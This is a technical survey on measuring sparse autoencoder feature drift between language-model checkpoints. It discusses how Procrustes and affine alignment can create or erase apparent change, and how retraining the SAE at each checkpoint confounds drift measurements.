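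Studies of fine-tuning often look for changes in how strongly features activate. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs every checkpoint through one fixed SAE and defines a feature's drift as the change in its mean activation between the first and last checkpoints. Fitting an affine map between checkpoints beforehand would remove much of this drift. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) ranks features by how much they shift when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is trained on a mathematics dataset, then sets the most shifted features to zero and measures mathematical accuracy. It concludes that fine-tuning mainly affects a small set of features tied to particular abilities.

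In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) looked for the main directions of this drift by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and comparing its activations with the original model's on held-out examples. After 2,000 training examples of a task about whether one sentence implies another, the average raw cosine between the two models' activations at layer 22 was still 0.960. But when Chopra ran both sets of activations through the original model's SAE, the cosine between the resulting feature activations was only 0.557.

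The drift was concentrated in a few directions. After subtracting the average change, Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 79% of the remaining variance at layer 7 and 33% at layer 22. An affine map could remove such drift wherever it is a linear function of the original activations. The drop to 0.557 shows that many feature activations can change even when the raw cosine is high. It doesn't measure changed behaviour, since a tiny shift can switch a feature on or off if it is close to its threshold.

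### Testing the reader weights

These cases suggest a test. Let R be the rotation fitted from B to A, so that x_b R = x_a, and let w_a and w_b be the same reader at the two checkpoints, with the learned gains absorbed. The reader has the same effect only if w_b · x_b = w_a · x_a. Rotating both vectors leaves a dot product unchanged, so

w_b · x_b = w_b R · x_b R = w_b R · x_a

If the activations span the whole space, this equals w_a · x_a for every activation only if w_b R = w_a. A rotation that doesn't change the model's function must therefore also map every reader from B to A, including the unembedding. In the earlier 30-degree example, R maps the reader (0.87, 0.50) back to (1, 0), as required. In the French and legal example, it maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the test fails.

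Real readers also change during training, so none will match exactly. It is more useful to compare the mismatch with rotation, ‖w_b R − w_a‖, to the mismatch without it, ‖w_b − w_a‖. If the basis has rotated, applying R should reduce the mismatch, as it does from 0.52 to 0 in the 30-degree example. If the features have moved but the readers have not, applying R increases the mismatch, as it does from 0 to 1.41 in the French and legal example.

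Reader matrices may differ in directions that the activations never occupy, so it is safer to compare their outputs on real text than their weights. Training could also reorder the neurons within a block, in which case the rows of the reader matrices would no longer correspond between checkpoints. The unembedding avoids the reordering problem because each of its rows belongs to a particular token.

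This test covers only rotations. A constant offset passes it trivially, since R is the identity and the readers haven't changed. Checking an offset requires applying the readers to the difference in means, μ_b − μ_a, and seeing whether the result is large compared with their usual outputs. A stretch is only a change of basis if the readers shrink by the same factor. If the first feature has doubled and its reader is still (1, 0) rather than (0.5, 0), the change is real.

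A behavioural version of the test covers all three cases. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a map into another network's later layers. Here, the researcher would feed B's activations through the fitted map into A's later layers and compare the output with B's own. In the French and legal example, A's reader would output 2 where B's outputs 1. Measuring only accuracy could miss the problem, because the stitched model would give A's answers, which may also be accurate.

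The alignment map should be fitted to activations rather than trained on outputs. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) warns that a map can succeed while ignoring natural variation in the target network's activations.

Steering experiments provide some evidence about the components that read the residual stream, without requiring a fitted map between checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four personality traits from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. These directions still strengthened the traits when added unchanged to the final instruction-tuned model. The final model's components must therefore still respond to the old coordinates to some extent, but they could do so even if the basis had rotated moderately.

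The later layers that read a direction can also change while the direction itself stays much the same. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They derived one backtracking direction from Llama-3.1-8B and another from a version trained to reason, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack, but neither had this effect on the base model. No alignment of the activations would reveal this difference, because most of it lies in how later layers use the direction.

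### Studies in which a rotation mattered

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and helps a model refuse the harmful ones. During instruction tuning of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, this direction turned steadily away from its original position, moving most sharply in the first of ten passes through the data. They then added a penalty for changes in an activation's component along the original direction. A mild penalty reduced both the turning and the loss of safety without hurting performance on the training tasks, but a strong penalty did hurt performance.

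If the rotation had been only a change of basis, it could not have weakened refusals. The penalty also limits other changes in the activations, so the experiment doesn't prove that the rotation was the cause. But the experiment is a good reason not to rotate the direction back before measuring it.

Other evidence comes from singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into input directions, output directions and the strengths that connect them. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Accuracy on a version with different card values peaked early and then fell, while accuracy on the original game kept rising. Restoring the earlier strengths made almost no difference to either accuracy. Restoring the earlier directions had much larger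 effects, and doing so in some layers of the Llama model recovered part of the lost accuracy.

This result is less specific than it sounds because the strengths had changed by at most 0.005, so restoring all of a matrix's old directions nearly restores the old matrix. But it still shows how much alignment can erase. Nearly all of the change in each matrix is one rotation of its inputs and another of its outputs, so a method that fitted these rotations separately for every matrix would find almost no difference between two checkpoints that play the game differently.

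*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to prevent the loss by penalizing changes in how each matrix connects its 768 strongest input and output directions. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on six other benchmarks from 54.08 to 52.66. With the penalty, the average was 53.41, and the mathematics score was also higher (39.20 against 37.81). For Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty made a negligible difference on the other benchmarks (43.40 against 43.31). The penalty limits stretching as well as rotation, so the gains on Qwen can't be attributed to preventing rotation alone.

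### What no rotation can erase

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that orthogonal maps preserve dot products and distances. So if two decoder directions were at a right angle in an earlier checkpoint and are at 70 degrees in a later one, no rotation can restore the right angle.

The spectrum of variances, meaning the variances along the activations' principal axes, is equally resistant. If X_b R = X_a for centred activations, then

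X_aᵀX_a = Rᵀ(X_bᵀX_b)R

If two checkpoints differ only by a rotation, their activation covariance matrices have the same spectrum. If two uncorrelated features both had variance 1 and the first doubles in strength, the spectrum goes from (1, 1) to (4, 1), and no rotation can reverse that. A real change can also leave the spectrum unchanged. For example, swapping two orthogonal features of equal length alters neither the spectrum nor the angle between them.

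Rotation also leaves some measures of individual concepts unchanged. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes each concept's activations by a central direction, the spread of angles around it and the range of lengths. A rotation can hide a change in the central direction, but not in the spread or the lengths. Centring the activations can alter all three measures.

The table assumes that the features' directions are linearly independent and, for the exchange, orthogonal. When features overlap more than that, a map may erase only part of a change.

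| Change between checkpoints | Centring | One overall scale | Rotation or reflection | Affine map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same vector added to every token | Erased | Survives | Survives | Erased |
| All activations grow by the same factor | Survives, except in the mean | Erased | Survives | Erased |
| Two features exchange directions | Survives, except in the mean | Survives | Erased | Erased |
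| One feature doubles in strength | Survives, except in the mean | Partly erased | Survives | Erased |
| The angle between two features changes | Survives | Survives | Survives | Erased |
| The spectrum of variances changes | Survives | Only a change in overall size is erased | Survives | Erased |
| A feature activates on different tokens | Survives, except in the mean | Survives | Survives, unless other features carry the old pattern | Survives, unless other features carry the old pattern |

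## When does alignment create apparent change?

Alignment creates apparent change when the fitted map turns features whose directions did not change between checkpoints. If some features have turned and others haven't, a least-squares fit does this even with unlimited text, because its single map is a compromise between the two groups. With too little text, or text of only one kind, estimation error can also turn features when none have changed direction.

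### One feature turns by 40 degrees

Suppose two features have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at checkpoint A, and their centred activations are independent. By checkpoint B, the first feature has turned 40 degrees, to (0.77, 0.64), and the second hasn't moved. The raw cosines between each feature's directions at A and B are 0.77 and 1, which correctly measure how much each feature turned.

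Now fit a rotation from B to A. If it turns B's activations back by an angle φ, the first feature ends up 40° − φ from its old direction and the second ends up φ away from its own. Procrustes maximizes the sum of dot products between partners, which for independent features is proportional to

v₁ cos(40° − φ) + v₂ cos φ

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two features' activations. Setting the derivative to zero gives

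v₁ sin(40° − φ) = v₂ sin φ

With equal variances, φ is 20 degrees, and both features seem to have moved by 20 degrees. Otherwise, the fit aligns the stronger feature more closely.

| Variance of turning and fixed feature | Turning feature seems to move | Fixed feature seems to move | EV unaligned | EV after rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 9 | 36° | 4° | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 1 | 20° | 20° | 0.77 | 0.88 |
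| 9 and 1 | 4° | 36° | 0.58 | 0.96 |

In the last row, a researcher who trusted the aligned cosines would report that the wrong feature had moved. Explained variance rises from 0.58 to 0.96 there, which suggests that the alignment worked very well. It can't be used to detect the error, because it also ends at 0.96 in the first row, where the aligned cosines are roughly right.

The angle between the two features has shrunk from 90 degrees to 50, and no rotation can change that. But the activations alone don't reveal which feature moved. Procrustes in effect decides by variance, which has nothing to do with the question. Comparing raw coordinates gives the right answer only if the basis held still, and the reader weights are the best independent evidence on that. (An affine map would send both directions back to where they started, so it would create no false movement, but it would erase the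 real one.)

In more dimensions, the same balance holds in every plane. After the fit, the remaining turns cancel when each feature is weighted by its variance. So if only one feature has really turned, at least one other must appear to turn the opposite way.

When one feature turns, how far alignment makes the others seem to move depends on the direction of the turn. Suppose there are 512 perpendicular features of equal variance. If one turns by 40 degrees towards another, the second seems to move by 20 degrees and the remaining 510 don't seem to move. If it turns towards a direction that all 511 others share equally, each of them seems to move by only 0.9 degrees. In both cases, the feature that turned seems to move by only 20 degrees instead of 40. Large false movements should therefore mostly affect features that lie close to the plane in which a strong feature has turned.

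### Pinocchio's nose

Biologists met this problem decades ago in geometric morphometrics, the statistical study of biological shape. Researchers mark corresponding points, called landmarks, on each specimen, such as the tip of a beak or the edge of an eye socket. They then shift, rotate and rescale the specimens to minimize the squared distances between matching landmarks. If one landmark has moved a long way, the fit reduces the mismatch there by displacing all the others.

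Morphometricians call this the Pinocchio effect. *Dysmorphometrics* (2012) illustrates it with a face whose nose tip grows forward by 30 millimetres. After a Procrustes fit, differences appear across the rest of the face, even though it hasn't changed. To correct this, the paper uses a robust fit, which limits the influence of landmarks that match badly.

In the early 1980s, palaeontologists proposed "resistant" fits, which use medians instead of squared distances. Marugán-Lobón (2025), in *Median-based resistant methods in the current framework of Geometric Morphometrics*, argues for bringing them back, at least as a check, because least squares assumes roughly equal variance at every landmark. He compares both methods on 24 pterosaur skulls. Least squares spread the differences over the whole skull, while the median-based fit concentrated them in the beak. The main axis of difference accounted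 for 57.4% of the variation under least squares and 87.6% under the median-based fit.

A good objection to this argument is that shape is only the arrangement of landmarks relative to one another, so "the nose moved away from the face" and "the face moved away from the nose" describe the same change. Marugán-Lobón replies that the choice of description still affects the statistics, because false displacements at many landmarks look like correlations between them.

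The objection is weaker for two checkpoints because a model's later layers read particular directions in the residual stream, whereas a face has no fixed coordinate system. If a feature's direction and the weights that read it have both stayed the same, then in one sense the feature didn't move.

### Too little text, or text that is too narrow

Using more text reduces estimation error, though the amount needed can be surprisingly large. It doesn't fix the compromise in the 40-degree example, because the fit still converges to the wrong angle.

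Suppose checkpoints A and B share a basis of 512 dimensions with equal variance, but half of the variance at B is unrelated to the activations at A. The correct rotation is the identity, but a rotation fitted on n independent tokens turns a typical direction by roughly √(512/(2n)) radians, which is about 9 degrees for 10,000 tokens and 3 degrees for 100,000. The error is larger on real text, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent and directions with little variance are more sensitive to noise.

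When Sweeney fitted an alignment between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version using 39 tokens, 47.3% of coordinates had a negative sign, as if they had reversed. With 27,044 tokens, the share fell to 4.2%. In a separate control, Sweeney shuffled the tokens so that the pairs no longer corresponded, and about half of the signs were negative by chance. The apparent reversals in the smallest fit were therefore close to what noise would produce.

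Sweeney also built a test with a known answer. He relabelled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the start of nine fine-tuning runs, recorded the relabelling and kept it fixed during training. After 1,500 steps, a single fit between the base model and the final checkpoint, on about 500 tokens, recovered the recorded position of only 27.9% of coordinates on average. Keeping the initial map without refitting recovered all of them. For one pair of runs compared after 200 steps, recovery rose from 28% with 39 tokens to 99% with 7,873 and 100% with 33,678, so the apparent reshuffling came from the fit in at least that pair.

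Fitting many maps between closely spaced checkpoints and multiplying them usually worked better, but one bad fit can ruin the combined map. In one Llama-3.2-1B run, two fits six steps apart displaced 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 coordinates. Nearly all the later fits were exact, yet the combined map was right for only 0.29% of coordinates.

Fitting the map on a narrow set of prompts causes a more persistent error. In a fit on one sample of Wikipedia text, 29 coordinates seemed to have reversed between the base and mathematics models. Thirteen of these apparent reversals recurred on a second Wikipedia sample, one on programming problems, and none on school mathematics problems. Testing the map on held-out Wikipedia text would therefore have confirmed almost half of them.

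### An SAE that worked better without alignment

The most direct evidence on dictionaries comes from the same two Qwen models. Sweeney trained an SAE with 6,144 features on layer 14 of the base model, using encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code. He then ran it on the mathematics model's activations, first without alignment and then with each of three alignment maps fitted on Wikipedia text. He measured reconstruction error on other Wikipedia text, scaled so that always predicting the average activation gives an error of 1.

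| Map between the models | SAE reconstruction error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.673 |
| Permutation of coordinates | 0.817 |
| Signed permutation | 0.942 |
| Rotation or reflection | 1.115 |

For comparison, the SAE scored 0.301 on its own model, and a new SAE trained on the mathematics model scored 0.329 there.

Each kind of map in the table includes the ones above it as special cases, so by a shared criterion it should match the activations used for fitting at least as well as they do. But the SAE's reconstructions got worse with each step down the table. After the best rotation, they were less accurate than simply predicting the average activation for every input.

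Without alignment, the error is 0.372 higher than on the SAE's own model, and some of that increase presumably reflects real change in the model. With the rotation, the increase is 0.814, so using it to measure drift would more than double the estimate.

The result covers one layer, one SAE and one pair of models, and it doesn't distinguish between the two possible causes. The rotation may have been a compromise between features that moved and features that didn't, or it may have fitted peculiarities of Wikipedia text. Rotation had mixed results for steering. When Sweeney transferred a steering vector for positive sentiment from the base model to the mathematics model, the rotated vector had the largest effect (1.342, against 1.176 without alignment). For transfer in the opposite direction, it had the smallest (0.794 against 0.938).

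### Evidence from historical word vectors

Later studies of historical word vectors found the same problem in the Procrustes alignment that Hamilton and colleagues introduced. Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2020), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, point out that its objective contradicts its purpose, which is to find words that have moved. The fit tries to match every word to its earlier position, including words that have moved, and may push unchanged words apart to do so. They also found that the list of most-changed words varied a good deal when they retrained the word vectors on the same text.

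Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019), in *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*, demonstrated the effect with ten random points in a plane. They rotated nine of them exactly and replaced the tenth pair with two unrelated points. Procrustes recovered the rotation perfectly from the nine good pairs, but misplaced all ten points when the bad pair was included.

One solution is a noise-aware fit, which treats each pair as either aligned or noise. It starts with an ordinary Procrustes rotation fitted to all pairs, then uses the distance remaining between the two members of each pair to estimate how likely that pair is to be aligned. It drops the pairs that are more likely to be noise than aligned, refits the rotation on the rest, and repeats until the share of aligned pairs stabilizes.

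On Hamilton and colleagues' vectors for the 1900s and 1990s, this fit left out all ten of the words that had seemed to change most. It also corrected the alignment of some unchanged words. The nearest 1900s neighbours of the modern words "car", "driver" and "eve" were "cab", "stepped" and "anniversary" under ordinary Procrustes, but under the noise-aware fit each word's nearest neighbour was itself. These are three chosen examples, though, and the fit classed 45.5% of all pairs as noise. Nearly half of the vocabulary is unlikely to have changed meaning, so many of those pairs probably had poorly estimated vectors.

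Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) measured the noise with a control in *Time-Out*. They trained word vectors on American English from the 1920s to the 1970s and on a copy of that corpus with its text shuffled across the decades. Any change that a method finds in the shuffled copy must be noise. With Procrustes alignment, the average cosine distance between decades was 0.033 higher in the real corpus than in the shuffled one. The difference was 0.059 with a method that trains all decades together in one space and so needs no alignment. They interpret the larger difference as less noise.

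Training the decades together also lets each decade's vectors benefit from text in all the others. Dubossarsky and colleagues estimated the size of this benefit using vectors built from word counts, which need no rotation. Joint training widened the gap for these vectors by only 0.005, from 0.028 to 0.033. If joint training helps both kinds of vector about equally, alignment probably accounts for most of the 0.026 difference between the first two methods.

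### How far the analogy goes

The mathematics is the same for checkpoints, so a few strongly changed features can displace unchanged ones, just as changed words can.

Linguists comparing word vectors from different periods had little choice about aligning them, because separately trained vectors can come out in any orientation. But a later checkpoint inherits its coordinates from an earlier one, so comparing checkpoints without aligning them is a serious alternative. The closest equivalent in linguistics is a technique that Hamilton and colleagues mention but didn't need, which starts each period's training from the previous period's vectors.

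A word has one vector per decade, so a robust fit can leave out individual words. But a token's activation is a sum of many features, so the fit can leave out a changed feature only by dropping every token on which that feature is active.

The shuffled corpus has no simple counterpart for checkpoints either. Comparing a checkpoint with itself doesn't work as a control, because the two sets of activations are identical and Procrustes returns the identity in every direction they determine. The measured noise would be zero however unreliable the method was.

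### Robust fitting

A robust fit reduces the influence of pairs that match badly. Suppose the two features in the 40-degree example are never active on the same token, and the fit minimizes the sum of distances instead of squared distances. It then aligns one feature exactly and leaves the other off by the full 40 degrees, instead of dividing the 40 degrees between them.

This method aligns the feature with the larger total activation. If the features are active equally often and the turning feature has nine times the variance, its activations are three times as large, so the method aligns that feature. The fixed feature then seems to have moved by 40 degrees, more than the 36 degrees from least squares. Scaling every token's activation to the same length would make the result depend on how often each feature is active, which doesn't solve the problem because a common feature can move as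 easily as a rare one.

Robust fits also need enough unaffected tokens. Sweeney's SAE uses 32 features for each token. If 1% of features had changed, and all features were equally common and independent, about 72% of tokens would be unaffected. If 10% had changed, only about 3% of tokens would be unaffected, so a broad change in the model would leave almost none to fit on.

The spiders in Marugán-Lobón's study show another limit. Carrying eggs swells the abdomens of female spiders, but the median-based fit showed hardly any difference between the sexes in the abdomen and put most of it in the front of the body. Marugán-Lobón counts this as a success because the front of the body does differ between the sexes, and least squares had blurred that difference. But the median-based fit also made the swollen abdomen look nearly unchanged, so it can't be relied on to identify which part changed.

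### Fitting on stable anchors

Another approach is to fit the map only on anchors, which are items the researcher believes haven't changed. In the 40-degree example, using the fixed feature as the only anchor gives exactly the right answer, but using the turning feature instead makes it appear fixed and makes the fixed feature appear to turn.

Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*, fitted a separate linear map for each word, using the words closest to it as anchors. They assumed most words had kept their meaning, and took a word's failure to align as a sign that its meaning had changed. But if a word's neighbours move with it, the local map fits their shared movement and hides the change. Gonen and colleagues observed words that moved with most of their neighbours.

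Choosing anchors is difficult because it requires knowing what changed. Choosing features with high raw cosines assumes that the basis did not change, which the fit was supposed to test. Choosing features with high cosines after a first alignment carries over that alignment's errors. With variances of 9 and 1, this second method would select the feature that had rotated.

Choosing anchor features that activate on the same tokens at both checkpoints avoids using coordinates, but a feature can keep its activations and still change direction, as the first feature does in the example. Better evidence that a feature is a good anchor would be that the layers reading it still respond to it in the same way. Even then, a few good anchors determine the rotation only in the directions they span.

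### Shrinking the map towards the identity

The penalty κ‖R − I‖², which fixes the rotation in directions the data don't constrain, also limits false movement. In the worst case in the table, the turning feature has nine times the variance of the fixed one. Setting κ to 10, the total variance of the two, reduces the fixed feature's apparent movement from 36 degrees to 12 and raises the turning feature's from 4 to 28. Both angles are still wrong, but the turning feature now correctly appears to move more than the fixed one.

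The penalty limits the correction even when the basis really has turned. If both features had rotated by 40 degrees, the same penalty would let the fit remove only 13 of them, leaving 27 degrees of false drift in each. Choosing κ by explained variance on held-out text doesn't solve this. It can detect overfitting, but in the 40-degree example the misleading compromise does reduce the squared error on new text, so this method would lead to choosing no penalty.

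Sweeney's SAE comparison supports leaving the coordinates unchanged, the extreme form of shrinkage, for one model and its fine-tuned descendant. On McCann's Pythia checkpoints, however, the SAE worked far better after a full rotation.

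## How much apparent drift comes from retraining the dictionary?

Retraining the dictionary may account for most of the apparent drift in fine-tuning. In the most direct test so far, retraining an SAE on an unchanged model reproduced more than 90% of the drift between fine-tuning checkpoints, though that figure is for one type of SAE at one layer. Aligning the bases can't remove this drift, because two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint receive identical activations. The best rotation between those activations is the identity, which leaves any differences between the dictionaries unchanged.

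### Two SAEs on one model

The 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between two SAEs wasn't unique to that pair. They trained seven more with different random seeds, and on average about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

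Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. If the two SAEs had come from different checkpoints, a researcher might have concluded that the model had lost the citation feature during training.

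In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7 to measure how often each feature reappears. Each SAE was trained on a billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The average feature had a match, meaning a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the other SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match, so their figures are lower. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

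| SAE type | Active features per token | EV | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible type of SAE also reconstructs the activations least well. More training helps, but the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the freedom the optimizer has when the encoder and decoder are separate, and reports a training method that makes SAEs from different seeds agree more closely.

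Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them hurt reconstruction much less. Together they span nearly the same subspace in every SAE, so they aren't random, but their individual directions within it differ between SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

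Retraining the SAE can make a group of related features appear to reorganize even when the model has not changed, which could be mistaken for drift. A rotation fitted to activations does not remove this difference between dictionaries. One fitted to decoder directions could remove some of it, which would make the dictionaries look more reproducible than they are.

### What unrelated dictionaries would score

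Researchers can calculate how well two random dictionaries would match. Let F(t) be the probability that two random directions have a cosine below t. If a dictionary has m independent random directions, the probability that all their cosines with a given direction are below t is F(t)ᵐ. This is the cumulative distribution of the highest cosine, and its mean is the random-dictionary null for nearest-neighbour matching.

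In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the null, the similarity expected between unrelated dictionaries, to within 0.03% of measured values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the null of about 0.30. On Pythia-410M, well-trained SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the null, which would be an average cosine of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for dictionaries of 1,000 to 10,000 features in that model's 1,024 dimensions.

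*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes short training runs in which reconstruction seemed to have converged but the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the null. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2.2% of its features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a match. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's features have settled. This is one reason Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want researchers to report consistency between runs as a standard measure.

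The random null assumes that the two dictionaries started from independent weights. Suppose instead that they started from the same weights, and that training moved each decoder direction to a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. If the two movements were unrelated, the final directions would still have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This much movement is realistic, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the decoder directions of a baseline SAE at a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points and describes that limit as consistent with ordinary training.

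Paulo and Belrose warn that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so matches between its layers may come partly from that shared seed. Features at the same position in two dictionaries don't necessarily have the same meaning. In one example from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, feature 2782 responds to the word "average" in the small-data SAE, while its match in the large-data SAE, also number 2782, responds to mathematical formatting.

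### SAE-Track

Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, deliberately carries weights over from one SAE to the next. It trains the first SAE from scratch on the first checkpoint of Pythia-410M, using 300 million tokens. Each later SAE starts from the previous one's weights and trains on the next checkpoint's activations, with 5 million tokens for each of the first few checkpoints and 15 million for each of the rest. Feature 12 in one SAE therefore develops directly from feature 12 in the one before, so the features don't need to be matched. The series covers nearly 60 of the model's 154 checkpoints.

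Xu and colleagues compared each decoder direction with its own final version, without aligning the bases. Similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and then levelled off at a high value. They also read the texts that activated each feature most strongly to judge when its meaning had settled, and found that its direction often kept moving afterwards. The results were similar at other layers and in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, and largely similar in two GPT-2 models. They conclude that a model keeps adjusting the geometry of its features after their meanings are fixed.

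That is one of three explanations. Basis movement or SAE retraining could also have turned the directions. Each explanation makes different predictions if it acts alone:

| Test | Basis movement | SAE retraining | Real reorganization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the SAE on an unchanged model | No drift | The same drift | No drift |
| Apply a rotation fitted to the activations | Drift disappears | Drift remains | Drift remains, unless the change was itself a rotation |
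| Compare angles between features | Unchanged | Changed, especially among rarer features | Usually changed |
| Repeat the SAE training with another seed | Features move the same way | Features move differently | Features move the same way |
| Compare the reader weights | They turn with the features | No change | They needn't turn with the features |

Even small changes from retraining could add up over a long series of dictionaries. Independent random turns in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their cosines multiply. If each retraining left a direction at a cosine of 0.99 with its previous version, 56 retrainings would reduce the cosine between the first and last versions to 0.57.

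Steady drift of this kind can't explain the whole pattern. It would make similarity to the final direction rise fastest just before the end, but Xu and colleagues found that similarity levelled off. Retraining noise could still account for the smaller movements of features whose meanings had settled, and for some of the levelling off if the noise faded as the SAEs converged.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that training an SAE twice on the same activations can give different features. They were also concerned that early SAEs might use up the dictionary's capacity and leave later ones unable to learn new features, so as a control they ran the series backwards, from the final checkpoint's SAE to the earliest. The backward series showed much the same pattern, which is good evidence against the capacity problem.

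The backward series doesn't separate the three explanations. It also retrains the SAE at every step and passes through the same changes of basis, so both effects would appear in either direction. Isolating the effect of retraining requires retraining the SAE the same number of times on a single unchanged checkpoint.

The evidence that features form gradually is stronger, because Xu and colleagues measured how similar a feature's top activations are to one another within each checkpoint, and a rotation doesn't affect those similarities.

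### The null step

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper titled *Retraining Is the Confound*, provides the missing control for fine-tuning. The experiments use a small public model with an 896-dimensional residual stream and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Of the five fine-tuning runs, one was supervised and four used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. One of the PPO runs used shuffled labels. The researchers trained 112 SAEs in total, covering four layers at each checkpoint, and started each SAE from the previous one, as SAE-Track does.

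For the null step, they retrained the base model's SAE with the same recipe on activations from the base model itself. The model is frozen, so any movement of the decoder directions must come from retraining. They repeated this with about a dozen seeds at each layer. They also ran series of seven null steps, with three seeds per layer, which can show whether the movement keeps accumulating or levels off.

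The share of drift due to retraining is the drift in the null step as a percentage of the drift between real checkpoints. For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, it was 95.1%, or 91.3% after a correction for frozen features. Frozen features never activate, so they receive no gradient and can't move. They lower the average drift, which skews the comparison if one set of SAEs has more of them than the other. If the share is a simple ratio of averages, the correction implies that the SAEs from real checkpoints had about 4% fewer moving features than those from the null steps.

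Suppose the average decoder cosine falls by 0.100 between two real checkpoints. At the corrected share, retraining would account for about 0.091 of that drop, leaving about 0.009 for real change and basis movement combined.

The release also covers TopK SAEs, and the researchers report several limits of their experiments. The layer 23 results are unusable because the mean dominates the activations there and no SAE reconstructed them acceptably. The researchers also discarded an earlier set of BatchTopK SAEs after finding that the activation threshold had received no gradient. The most important limit is that they repeated the SAE training with different seeds but did not repeat the fine-tuning. All the comparisons with real checkpoints therefore depend on one sequence of checkpoints, and another fine-tuning run could give a different share.

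The 95.1% figure also can't be applied to SAE-Track. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining does, so the same amount of retraining noise would be a smaller share of the total drift in pretraining. In addition, Xu and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which were the most reproducible type in the GPT-2 comparison.

Noise from retraining may be greater at early checkpoints. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. They compared separate seeds rather than successive retrainings, but their result is a good reason to measure the noise at several checkpoints instead of assuming that it stays constant.

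Using one frozen SAE for every checkpoint avoids retraining noise, and a crosscoder also removes the need for separate SAEs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* applied a frozen SAE to 13 checkpoints and found that most of the change was in about ten features. The largest change in a feature's mean activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. Chopra argues that any change in a frozen SAE's outputs must reflect a real shift in the model's representations. Freezing the SAE does rule out retraining as the cause, but the shift could still be a change of basis that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A frozen dictionary also can't show whether a decoder direction has moved, or add a direction for a new feature.

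### Combining the null step with an alignment

A researcher who needs separate SAEs can correct for both the basis and retraining. For checkpoints A and B, this means aligning the activations first and retraining afterwards:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same text and fit a rotation from B's activations to A's.
2. Use it to carry B's activations into A's coordinates.
3. Retrain A's SAE on those carried activations.
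4. Separately, retrain A's SAE on A's own activations, with the same text, number of tokens and settings. This is the null step.
5. Compare both new decoders with the original one.

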